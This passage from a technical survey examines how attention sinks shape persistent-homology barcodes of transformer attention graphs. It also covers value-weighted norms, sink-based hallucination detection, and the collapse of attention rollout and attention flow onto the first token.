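A, B, C and D still have the same pattern of strong and weak ties among themselves, but the barcode does not show their ring while S is in the graph. Deleting S would restore an H1 bar that runs from 0.84 to 0.92.

If symmetrisation takes the larger weight, a sink is certain to meet the condition when every other token gives it at least half of its attention, because no other weight in those rows can then exceed one half. Averaging can break this guarantee. Below one half, loops can form, even when the sink receives at least 35% of every token's attention. Suppose a decoder-only head has the tokens S, A, B and C, in that order, with S as the sink. A gives 0.35 to S, B and C each give 0.45 to S and 0.45 to A, and C gives 0.05 to B. Each token's remaining attention goes to itself. The ring S–B–A–C forms at distance 0.55 and lasts until 0.65, when the edge S–A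 divides it into two filled triangles.

A sink that falls short of the condition still limits how long loops last. In *Ripser*, which describes a widely used program for computing barcodes, Bauer (2019) points out that once one point has edges to all the others, the complex is a cone and has no holes from then on, so the program can stop there. If every token gives a sink a weight of at least m, all loops must end by distance 1 − m.

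All of this depends on filling in the triangles. In the plain graph that Samaga and colleagues use, every edge between two non-sink tokens closes a cycle through s, so under the same condition the number of loops equals the number of those edges.

### Zero loops in decoder-only models

Ruscio and colleagues computed barcodes from 1 minus the attention weight for 500 Wikipedia sentences on mathematics and science, each 6 to 50 tokens long. In the Pythia models, a family of decoder-only models, the average number of loops (β₁) was 0.00 in both early and late layers. They interpret this as a star-like graph that routes information through a central token. They also give results for other models:

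| Model | Sinks, according to Ruscio and colleagues | Loops, early layers | Loops, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2.8B, 6.9B and 12B) | one central token | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the first token | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | several weaker ones | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT-base | start and end markers | 15.40 | 2.79 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | start and end markers | 19.69 | 3.11 |

The cone argument would explain the zeros if almost every decoder-only graph had a dominant sink. There is little evidence of one in Pythia, where the most attended token is the word "the" and only one to four heads in each model specialise in it. The absence of loops doesn't establish that the graph is a star, since a chain of tokens has no loops either. The number of components is about 25.7 in all three Pythia models and barely changes between layers, which suggests that it counts H0 bars and so mainly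 reflects the number of tokens in the sentence rather than the presence of a sink.

Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain with the cone argument. Ruscio and colleagues describe its attention as divided among several sinks that each receive 10–15%, far below the 50% that would guarantee a cone. With sinks this weak, at least a few of the 500 sentences would probably contain loops, though loops aren't inevitable.

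The software may offer a simpler explanation. In a decoder-only model, every attention weight above the diagonal is zero, so every distance there is 1. The Python version of Ripser by Tralie and Saul (2018) reads only the distances above the diagonal when given an ordinary dense matrix with zeros on the diagonal. Ruscio and colleagues don't mention symmetrising their matrices. If they didn't symmetrise them, the program could have placed every pair of tokens at distance 1. All edges and triangles would then enter together, and no loop could appear, with or without a sink.

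This is a conjecture. Subtracting attention weights from 1 usually leaves nonzero numbers on the diagonal, and Tralie and Saul's program passes such matrices to a separate routine, which may handle them differently. According to its documentation, another implementation, giotto-ai's `gph.ripser_parallel` function, applies the upper-triangle rule to all dense matrices and treats the diagonal entries as the thresholds at which points appear. Under those rules, an unsymmetrised decoder-only matrix still couldn't produce a loop. The zeros are weak evidence about sinks until someone reruns the analysis with symmetrised matrices, which would settle the matter.

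The encoder results are more informative, because BERT has real weights on both sides of the diagonal. The share of its attention that goes to sinks rises from 32% in the first layer to 77% in the last, while the number of loops falls from 15.40 to 2.79. This fits the cone argument. XLM-RoBERTa fits it less well. Its loops also become much rarer, but its sink share peaks at 85% in layer 21 and falls back to 44% in the final layer. The shares for both models count every token above a percentile cut-off as a sink, whereas the cone argument requires one dominant token.

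### Detecting hallucinations from sinks alone

If sinks determine so much of the barcode, a detector that measures them directly might do as well as a topological one. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) introduces such a detector, SinkProbe. It scores each token in each head by the average attention the token receives from itself and all later tokens, then passes the k largest scores per head to a logistic regression. The highest-scoring token is almost always in the prompt and is typically the marker that opens the text. The lower a sink ranks, the more likely it is to come from the generated answer. The top sinks in both the prompt and the answer are mostly special tokens, spaces, punctuation and formatting.

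Binkowski and colleagues argue that several earlier detectors, including TOHA, measure sinks indirectly. Edges to sinks are short, so they are likely to enter the tree that attaches the response to the prompt. The cone argument makes this exact for strong sinks. If every response token gives at least half of its attention to one sink in the prompt, each attaches to the prompt through that sink, and TOHA's score per response token is one minus the average attention these tokens give the sink. A response that attended almost entirely to the opening marker would therefore appear closely tied to the prompt, even if it used none of the prompt's content. TOHA could still detect such a response if correct answers had even stronger ties to the words they copy.

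They also prove a result about an earlier detector that uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that mathematicians often use to study how well connected a graph is. In their version, the Laplacian is D − A, where A is the attention matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of sink scores. In a decoder-only model, this matrix has only zeros above the diagonal, and the eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries:

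λᵢ = sᵢ − aᵢᵢ

Here sᵢ is token i's sink score and aᵢᵢ is its attention to itself. The eigenvalues contain only these differences, so two heads could route attention between tokens quite differently and have identical eigenvalues. However, the proof requires directed attention. Symmetrisation puts nonzero weights above the diagonal, so the formula doesn't apply to the undirected graphs from which researchers compute barcodes.

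Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets of factual questions and mathematical problems. It had the highest AUC of seven attention-based methods in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat TOHA's topological score in 25. Its average lead over that score was only about 0.01, which is often less than the variation between cross-validation folds. The largest gap was on a set of mathematical word problems with Llama-3.1-8B, where SinkProbe scored 0.879 and the topological score 0.809. On TruthfulQA with Phi-3.5, the topological score led by 0.797 to 0.761.

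Binkowski and colleagues compared the features rather than the published detectors. The published TOHA averages the scores of a few selected heads, but they trained the same kind of classifier on its scores as on SinkProbe's. SinkProbe also had an advantage because it could use up to 100 numbers per head and they reported its best result from nine values of k. Still, the result is similar to AlMarri's for grammar, with simple averages of the weights doing about as well as topological features.

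Sinks often have small value vectors, but Binkowski and colleagues report that the SinkProbe classifier relies mostly on sinks with large ones, although it uses only attention weights. Their evidence is indirect. In Llama-3.2-3B, on two datasets, the classifier gives the most importance to middle layers, where the length of the attention output also differs most between hallucinated and correct answers. Some layers don't follow this pattern, and the length of the output also depends on the attention weights and the directions of the value vectors. They say the association doesn't imply causality and suggest testing for it by switching off heads or otherwise manipulating sinks. If the finding holds up, a graph of raw weights misses important information for this task, because it can't separate sinks with large value vectors from the rest.

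## Value-weighted norms

An attention weight fixes how much of a vector a token passes on, so the obvious correction is to measure the vector that arrives. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, did this with a measure that needs only one extra number per token in each head. In the weighted sum oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, they write vⱼ as a function of xⱼ, token j's vector as it enters the layer:

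vⱼ = f(xⱼ) = (xⱼWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here Wⱽ and bⱽ are the matrix and bias that produce the value vector, and Wᴼ is this head's part of the output matrix. Matrix multiplication is linear, so applying Wᴼ to each value vector separately gives the same output as applying it to their weighted sum. The value-weighted norm is the length of each term in the sum:

Nᵢⱼ = ‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = aᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

The attention weight can come outside the norm because it is never negative. Summing token j's contributions to token i across all heads, and then taking the norm of the sum, gives one matrix per layer instead of one per head.

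Some researchers use the length of the value vector before it is multiplied by the output matrix Wᴼ. This differs from the length after multiplication because Wᴼ stretches some directions more than others.

### The original findings on BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens per pair. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths ‖f(x)‖ averaged 22% of their mean. In the most uneven head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

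The tokens with the largest attention weights tended to have short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.34 for the marker that opens the text and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. As a result, the special tokens and punctuation contributed little to the output despite their large weights. This supports the view that BERT's heads direct surplus attention to the separator. It also casts doubt on any BERT attention graph whose spanning tree is a star around the separator, since very little may pass along the star's edges.

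Common words also had short vectors. A word's frequency rank, which is higher for rarer words, had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length and 0.06 with its attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that BERT reduces the contribution of common words through vector length, not attention weight. That conclusion is a little too strong, because without special tokens, commas and full stops the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight.

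They also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, where attention links each English word to the German words. They matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest norm, and compared these matches with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for norms. Averaged over all layers, it was 68.5% for weights and 60.4% for norms. The norms therefore seem to rank tokens more sensibly than the weights do, although a ranking can agree with human alignments without being faithful to the model's computation.

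### What the norms do to the graph

Value weighting multiplies each column of the attention matrix by a single number, the length of the corresponding token's value vector, so the order within a column stays the same. If token A attends to token j more than token B does, A still receives more from j after the weighting.

Value weighting can change the order of the entries within a row. Suppose a token gives 0.6 of its attention to the separator and 0.2 to a noun, and their vectors have lengths 1 and 5. The value-weighted norms are 0.6 and 1.0, so the noun has the stronger tie. In general, two entries swap order when the one with the smaller weight has the longer vector and the ratio of the lengths exceeds the ratio of the weights.

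Value weighting leaves zero attention weights at zero, so the graph of a decoder-only model still has one nonzero weight per pair of tokens. That weight now depends on the length of the earlier token's vector. In BERT, symmetrisation usually keeps the larger of a pair's two weights, so value weighting can also change which direction the edge represents.

If every vector in a head had the same length c, weighting would multiply every entry of the matrix by c. Edges would enter the filtration in the same order, the spanning tree would connect the same tokens and the same loops would form. The barcode would differ only in scale, and dividing the matrix by c would restore the original. The effect of weighting therefore depends on how unequal the lengths are. With the average spread in BERT, a token one standard deviation above the mean has a vector about 1.6 times as long as a token one standard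 deviation below it. Weighting can reverse the order of these two tokens only if their attention weights are within that factor of each other. But a sink whose vector is a tenth of the usual length falls behind every token that receives more than a tenth of the sink's weight.

This changes the condition under which a sink guarantees a star-shaped tree and no loops. Suppose that all other tokens have vectors of equal length, that the sink's vector is λ times as long, and that every token gives the sink at least a share p of its attention. If symmetrisation keeps the larger weight, each edge to the sink has a weight of at least λp, in units of the ordinary length, and no other edge can exceed 1 − p. The star is certain when λp ≥ 1 − p, or:

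p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

| Sink's vector length relative to the others (λ) | Attention share that guarantees a star |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 95% |

A star can still form well below these shares if the rest of the attention is thinly spread. For example, if a token gives 70% of its attention to a sink with λ = 0.1 and 3% to each of ten others, the sink's edge has a weight of 0.07 and the others have 0.03 each. Value weighting weakens a sink's edges, but in long texts they may still be the strongest.

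### How short the sink's vector is in newer models

Mean differences in BERT are modest, and BERT is an old model, so the case for value weighting today depends largely on attention sinks in decoder-only models. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) measured value vectors in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, before the output matrix is applied. The first token's vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as the median vector in the same head. They describe this as 3 to 10 times shorter, although a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times shorter.

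The other tokens in a head had vectors of nearly equal length. If the output matrix preserves this pattern, value weighting in these models shrinks the sink's column and barely changes the rest. Edges between the other tokens would then keep nearly the same order, and most of the change in the barcode would come from the sink's edges entering the filtration later.

Mudarisov and colleagues also recorded which token had the largest product of attention weight and vector length at each position. The sink was the most frequent such token in 20% to 24% of LLaMA-2-7B's heads, 41% of Mistral-7B's and about 60% of LLaMA-3.2-1B's. These figures may understate the sink's importance for the graph, because a token could also have the largest product at its own position, and the graph ignores edges from a token to itself. But the sink didn't necessarily have the largest product at every position in these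 heads, so the figures don't establish that their spanning trees are stars.

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, allow a more direct comparison between attention and output. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied "visual sinks", image tokens that receive at least 100 times the average attention within the image but lie outside the object that the question asks about. The table gives results for the seven models with strong visual sinks, in the layer where those sinks are strongest. The last column shows how similar the output's direction is with and without the visual sinks, where 1 means no change.

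| Model | Visual sinks' share of attention within the image | Length of their contribution, relative to the whole output | The same for the text sink | Output direction without visual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
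| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, visual sinks receive 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention within the image but contribute only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output's length. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the first counts only attention to the image while the second covers the output from both image and text. Better evidence is that the sinks' value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens, and that removing the sinks' contribution barely changes the output's direction.

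The text sink's value vector is about as short as those of the visual sinks, but it receives so much attention that its contribution is still 0.38 to 0.66 times as long as the whole output. A value-weighted graph of these models would lose most of the visual sinks' strong edges but could easily keep a star around the text sink.

In Gemma-4, the visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), these models have four or five sliding-window layers for every layer with full attention. In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens, and the question comes too far after the text sink to attend to it. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images until the whole prompt fitted in the window, between 37% and 49% of the question's attention moved to the text before the image. This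 suggests that the image tokens acted as sinks because the earlier text was out of reach, although shrinking an image also removes detail. If the result holds beyond the layer measured in each model, value weighting would leave visual sinks in place through much of Gemma-4.

### Deleting what the sink sends

If a sink's value vector is close to zero, setting it to exactly zero should make no difference. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the first token in two Qwen3 models. Zeroing the vector only in heads where the first token received more than 75% of the attention barely changed the average score on nine benchmarks, which went from 70.36 to 70.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 66.91 to 67.09 for Qwen3-14B.

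They also zeroed it in every head and called the loss "negligible". That is fair for Qwen3-14B, which fell to 65.90, but not for Qwen3-8B, which fell to 64.10. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 75.42 to 50.27, while its score on a set of mathematical word problems stayed about the same.

In heads with a strong sink, the raw weights greatly overstate what the first token contributes, and a value-weighted norm near zero describes its contribution better. In at least some of the other heads of Qwen3-8B, the model depends on the first token's contribution. Deleting the first token from every attention graph would therefore be a cruder correction than value weighting, which reduces the token's edge weights only where its vector is short.

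### Models with ordinary sink vectors

Some recent models have a built-in alternative to the sink: an extra learned number, called a sink logit, in the softmax denominator. It works like an additional token with no value vector, so any weight a head assigns to it adds nothing to the output.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained small models with and without a sink logit on the same text. At 124 million parameters, the first token's value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens without the sink logit and 0.99 times as long with it. At 350 million parameters, the ratio rose from 0.36 to 1.01. The first token's share of attention fell from 6.0% to 0.5% in the smaller model and from 11% to 0.7% in the larger one. With a sink logit, the raw attention graph therefore loses most of its sink even without value weighting, because the sink logit is not a node in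 the graph.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has a sink logit, shows a similar pattern. In its sliding-window layers, the first token receives only 0.3% of the attention and the length ratio is 0.98. But in six of its twelve full-attention layers, the first token still receives 9% to 17%, and its vector is 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as usual. In those six layers, value weighting would strengthen the first token's edges, whereas it weakens them in LLaMA and Mistral.

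Other designs make the value vectors more equal in length. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes an optional step that rescales every value vector to the same length before the model stores it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar normalisation of the vectors that serve as both keys and values, along with a sink logit. Value weighting should matter less in such models, but the output matrix is applied after the normalisation and can still make some vectors shorter than others, so the lengths need to be measured after that matrix, as in the original definition. DeepSeek-V4 also compresses blocks of tokens into single entries. Some columns of its attention matrices therefore don't correspond to individual tokens, and the matrices can't be turned directly into a token graph under any choice of weights.

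Some models, such as Qwen3-Next, also have gates, which multiply each head's output at token i by a number gᵢ computed from that token. Token j's contribution to token i then has length gᵢaᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, so the rows of the matrix need rescaling as well as the columns. If the gate acts on the value vectors instead, the analyst has to measure their lengths after the gate. In one of the gated models that Wang trained, the first token's value vector had ordinary length before the gate shortened it.

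### What a length leaves out

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. If two tokens each receive a weight of 0.4 and their vectors have length 5 but point in opposite directions, each has a value-weighted norm of 2. The graph then has two strong edges, although the two contributions sum to zero. The Gemma-4-12B sinks could contribute a vector 1.20 times as long as the entire output because the other tokens' contributions partly cancelled it.

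Measurements of direction suggest that the value vectors of ordinary tokens often cancel each other only slightly. In the LLaMA and Mistral models that Mudarisov and colleagues studied, the median cosine between the value vectors of two non-sink tokens was about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. The cosine between the sink's value vector and those of other tokens was about −0.1 to −0.2, so the sink slightly opposes them. Mudarisov and colleagues interpret this as a learned subtraction. If they are right, even a short sink vector has a function that can't be identified from its length alone.

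Two models can compute the same function and have different value-weighted norms. The attention weights in a row sum to one, so adding the same vector m to every f(xⱼ) adds m to the head's output, whatever the text. Subtracting m from the layer's output bias would then leave the model's behaviour and raw attention weights unchanged, but the lengths ‖f(xⱼ)‖ could all be different. In models with value biases, such as BERT, the measure therefore depends partly on how training divided a constant between the value bias and the output bias. Subtracting the value bias's contribution from f would remove this ambiguity, but not a constant component that comes from the tokens' own vectors.

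The norms also have no upper limit. Vectors of length 4 are ordinary in BERT, and with a weight of 0.5 such a vector gives a norm of 2 and a distance of 1 − 2 = −1. The norms therefore need rescaling before they go into the usual formula for the attention graph, and the choice of rescaling affects the barcode.

Finally, value-weighted norms compare the vectors that tokens contribute to a head's output with each other, but not with the vector that the residual connection carries forward. A head might have one dominant edge in its graph and still change the receiving token's vector by less than 1%. Later layers might also respond weakly to a long vector or strongly to a short one. Several extensions include the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it, but they still don't trace the effect through the rest of the model.

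### The case for keeping the sink's weight

There is also an argument that value weighting discards something useful. A large weight on a sink may say little about the sink, but it does show that the head is adding little from the rest of the text. Fu and colleagues make this precise. If the sink s has a value vector of approximately zero, the output is approximately:

oᵢ ≈ (1 − aᵢₛ) Σⱼ≠ₛ ãᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

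Here ãᵢⱼ is the attention weight after rescaling the non-sink weights to sum to one. The factor 1 − aᵢₛ scales the head's output, so a head that gives 90% of its attention to the sink produces an output one tenth as large as it would if that attention went to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

There is some evidence that this factor reflects how much a head matters. Mudarisov and colleagues switched off heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. On web text, the rank correlation between a head's sink attention and this decline was −0.50 for LLaMA-3.2-1B, −0.39 for Gemma-2B and −0.31 for Mistral-7B, so heads with stronger sinks tended to matter less. On Wikipedia text, the correlations were only −0.13 to −0.21. SinkProbe successfully detects hallucinations from sink weights, which also suggests that these weights contain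 useful information.

Value weighting preserves this information until the matrices are rescaled. When a sink receives 90% of the attention, the other weights in the row are small, and they stay small after multiplication by ordinary vector lengths. Suppose two heads distribute attention among the non-sink tokens in the same proportions, but one gives 90% to a sink with a zero vector and the other gives it nothing. Their value-weighted matrices differ by a factor of ten, and dividing each by its largest entry makes them identical. A nearly inactive head and a fully active one would then have the same barcode, although the raw weights would distinguish them.

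The raw weight alone is still an unreliable sign of inactivity. The formula treats the sink's contribution as zero, which is badly wrong for the visual sinks in Gemma-4 and doubtful for the text sinks that supply 0.38 to 0.66 of the output's length in other vision-language models. It is better to build the graph from the value-weighted matrix and record each head's average sink weight and the length of the sink's vector as separate features. In a model with a sink logit, each row of attention weights returned by standard software sums to less than one, and the shortfall is the weight on the built-in sink.

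## Attention rollout and attention flow

A value-weighted norm still describes a single head in a single layer, where each vector may already be a mixture of many words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Its raw attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer, although it was right 96% of the time.

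### How the two methods work

Both methods start by averaging the attention matrices of all heads in each layer. If Aₗ is the average for layer l, the next step mixes it half and half with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

Mₗ = ½(I + Aₗ)

The identity matrix represents the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema reason that a layer adds AₗV to its input vectors V, giving (I + Aₗ)V, and that halving I + Aₗ makes each row sum to one again. This ignores how the value and output matrices transform the vectors. It also gives attention and the residual connection equal weight in every layer, regardless of how much each contributes.

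Attention rollout multiplies the mixed matrices together, from the chosen layer down to the first:

R = Mₗ Mₗ₋₁ ⋯ M₂ M₁

The entry Rᵢⱼ estimates how much of the vector at position i after layer l comes from input token j. It is the sum, over all routes from j to i through the layers, of the product of the weights along each route.

Attention flow treats the same weights as edge capacities in a graph. The graph has a node for every token at every layer and an edge for every entry of every Mₗ. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest flow from position i in layer l down to input token j, provided that no edge carries more than its capacity and every node in between passes on exactly what it receives. Repeating this for every i and j gives a flow matrix F.

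Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens, and we want the tie between position C after layer 2 and input token A.

| Route | Weight in layer 2 | Weight in layer 1 | Product | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| through B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| through C | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The rollout weight is 0.22 and the flow is 0.45. With two layers, no two of these routes share an edge, so the flow is the sum of their bottleneck capacities. In deeper models the routes overlap, and the algorithm must avoid using the same capacity twice. Flow is never smaller than rollout, because sending out one unit in rollout's proportions never exceeds any edge's capacity.

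Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as O(dn²) for rollout and O(d²n⁴) for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. With 12 layers and 128 tokens, these expressions come to about 197,000 and 39 billion. The rollout figure fits computing a single row of the matrix. Computing the whole matrix by standard multiplication takes on the order of dn³ steps, or about 25 million here, which is still a small computation.

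### What the matrices describe and what they leave out

In a raw attention matrix, rows and columns stand for vectors entering the same layer. In a rollout or flow matrix, a row stands for a vector after layer l and a column stands for an input word. The matrix therefore describes how the input reaches a layer rather than what any one head does there. A strong edge in the rollout graph for layer 10 might come from a single head in layer 3 or from many heads in different layers.

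Attention rollout partly fixes a defect of single-layer graphs, whose chains of edges don't match the routes that information takes. If B attends to A in layer 1 and C attends to B in layer 2, rollout adds a direct edge between A and C. This edge also helps to close the triangle A–B–C, so graphs that span several layers probably have fewer loops. But a chain of edges in a rollout graph still may not be a route. If C attends to B in layer 1 and B attends to A only in layer 2, the graph has the edges A–B and B–C, although no information from A has reached C.

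Averaging the heads loses the most information for topological analysis. If one head gives a token 0.9 of its attention and the other 11 heads give it none, the average is 0.075. BERT-base has 144 attention graphs per text but only 12 rollout graphs, one for each layer. Cherniavskii and colleagues selected individual heads, which is impossible with rollout graphs. The 12 rollout graphs also overlap heavily, because the matrix for layer 10 is the matrix for layer 9 multiplied by one more factor.

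Rollout or flow can be computed for one head at a time, but the result is hard to interpret. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) do this for flow in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* and advise caution, because every head works on the combined output of all the heads below it. Head 5 in layer 3 has no special connection to head 5 in layer 4, so a route that stays within "head 5" is artificial.

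Neither method uses the value vectors, the normalisation steps or the feed-forward networks. An attention sink with a short value vector therefore still counts at its full attention weight, and this error recurs in every layer where the sink appears.

### Why the rows of a rollout matrix become alike

Every row of a rollout matrix is a set of shares that sum to one, and each multiplication averages rows with one another. After enough layers, all rows may be nearly the same. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard tool from the theory of Markov chains:

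κ(R) = ½ maxᵢ,ₖ Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

The coefficient κ compares the two most different rows. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some two rows have no tokens in common. Let v be the average of the rows, and let 1vᵀ be the rank-one matrix in which every row equals v. Biccari and colleagues prove that, for n tokens, the total absolute difference between any row of R and v is at most 2κ(n − 1)/n. So when κ is small, the whole rollout matrix is close to 1vᵀ.

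They measured the coefficient in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token for each measurement. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a calculated value, 1/2ᴸ, which the coefficient would have after L layers if, within each layer, all tokens distributed their attention identically.

| Layers | Measured coefficient | Identical attention rows |
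|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The coefficient roughly halves with each layer. A single layer can't reduce it much more than that, because half of each mixed matrix is the identity, which keeps the rows different from one another. Biccari and colleagues prove that the coefficient for one layer is at least (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), or 0.49 with 72 tokens.

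These numbers may not carry over to language models. The measured values are close to those for identical attention rows, which suggests that the 72 tokens attended to much the same tokens. In a language model, many heads attend to neighbouring words, so the rows of distant tokens may have little in common and take longer to merge. The models also had no positional encoding and let every token attend to every other. Biccari and colleagues averaged the rollout matrices of all test cases before computing the coefficient. This can hide differences between rows in individual cases, and a topological study would build a separate graph for each text.

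They don't attribute the contraction to training, because they didn't measure the coefficient in untrained models. Training did change the common row v, whose total absolute difference from a uniform distribution was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and about 0.02 in randomly initialised ones.

### The barcode of identical rows

If every row of R equals v, then Rᵢⱼ = vⱼ, and taking the larger weight for each pair gives:

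w(i, j) = max(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Let m be the token with the largest share. Its edge to every other token has weight vₘ, and no edge in the graph is stronger. The first edges therefore enter the filtration at distance 1 − vₘ, and they include all the edges from m, which connect the whole graph. All n − 1 finite H0 bars end at this distance. There are no H1 bars, by the same cone argument that applies to a strong sink. The barcode contains only the number of tokens and the value of vₘ, and doesn't identify which token is m.

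Other kinds of symmetrisation keep more information about the shares. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, taking the larger weight gives three bars of length 0.6, averaging gives bars of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, and taking the smaller weight gives bars of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With averaging or the smaller weight, the barcode contains the whole list of shares in order of size, but the tree is still a star around m and there are still no loops.

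Real rollout matrices only approach this limit, and the Dobrushin coefficient κ bounds the difference. Two rows that each sum to one can't differ in any entry by more than half the sum of their absolute differences, so every Rᵢⱼ lies within κ of vⱼ. Each H0 bar's length is then within κ of 1 − vₘ, and by the stability theorem for barcodes, no H1 bar can be longer than 2κ. In the 11-layer models, where κ is 0.00076, loops would last at most about 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

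In those models, v was also close to an even spread, differing from it by a total of about 0.15. No measurement's share can therefore exceed 1/72 + 0.075, or about 0.09, so every H0 bar would be about 0.91 or longer. A classifier that rescales its features could still magnify the tiny differences between bars, but this would help only if those differences contained useful information.

### Drift towards the first token

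In decoder-only models, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row is a 1 followed by zeros in every layer. Any share of attention that reaches the first token stays there, and the common row is therefore also a 1 followed by zeros.

Rollout can be read as a random walk. A walker starts at position i in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each step according to the weights in the mixed matrix. The rollout weight Rᵢⱼ is the probability that the walker ends at input token j. The walker can stay in place or move back, but never forward. Suppose that in every layer, every token after the first sends at least a share ε > 0 of its attention to earlier tokens. After the half-and-half mixing, the walker moves back with a probability of at least ε/2 per layer until it reaches the first token, which takes at most i − 1 such moves. For a text of fixed length, the probability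 of reaching the first token therefore approaches 1 as the number of layers grows.

A strong sink makes this drift much faster. Suppose every token gives the first token at least 35% of its attention in every layer, in line with the sink shares that Ruscio and colleagues report. After L layers, at most 0.825ᴸ of each token's rollout weight lies outside the first token. This bound falls below one half after four layers, which guarantees a star without loops. After 32 layers it is about 0.2%, so every H0 bar is at most about 0.002 long. The assumption is generous because the reported share is typical rather than a minimum for every token and layer, but the drift doesn't need a sink in every layer.

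In fact, it needs no sinks at all. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) considers a causal model in which each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, with no residual connection. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the text, its influence on the final token after H layers has the density:

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With one layer, influence is spread evenly. Integrating the formula shows that the first tenth of the text has 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two, 60% after three, 80% after four and 92% after five. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* overstates this result by presenting it as the true origin of attention sinks, because a sink is a large weight within a single layer and this model has no such weights. The formula is better evidence that rollout may produce a star around the first token even if no head attends to that token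 more than to others.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the drift also occurs with learned attention. In causal networks made only of attention layers, with bounded weight matrices, all the influence moves to the first token as depth increases. This happens because the softmax never gives an allowed token a weight of exactly zero. If each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, the influence still moves to the first token, but more slowly. If the first K tokens form a prefix that all tokens can attend to, the influence moves to those K tokens instead.

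They also study attention that gives more weight to nearby tokens. If the attention score falls by m with each token of distance, t layers of attention give the most weight to a token roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) positions back. With m = 0.5, that is about 18 positions after 12 layers and 49 after 32. In a document of several thousand tokens, a rollout graph built from such heads could still have most of its weight near the diagonal.

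The proof by Wu and colleagues leaves out the residual connection. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes it, giving attention a share λₜ in layer t and the residual connection the rest. Under similar assumptions, rollout collapses onto the first token if the sum of λₜ over all layers grows without limit. If the sum stays finite, every later token keeps some of its own influence however deep the model is. Rollout fixes attention's share at ½ in every layer, so the sum grows without limit and rollout collapses. Herasimchyk and colleagues replace the ½ with shares measured in each model, which fit the measured influence of tokens much better.

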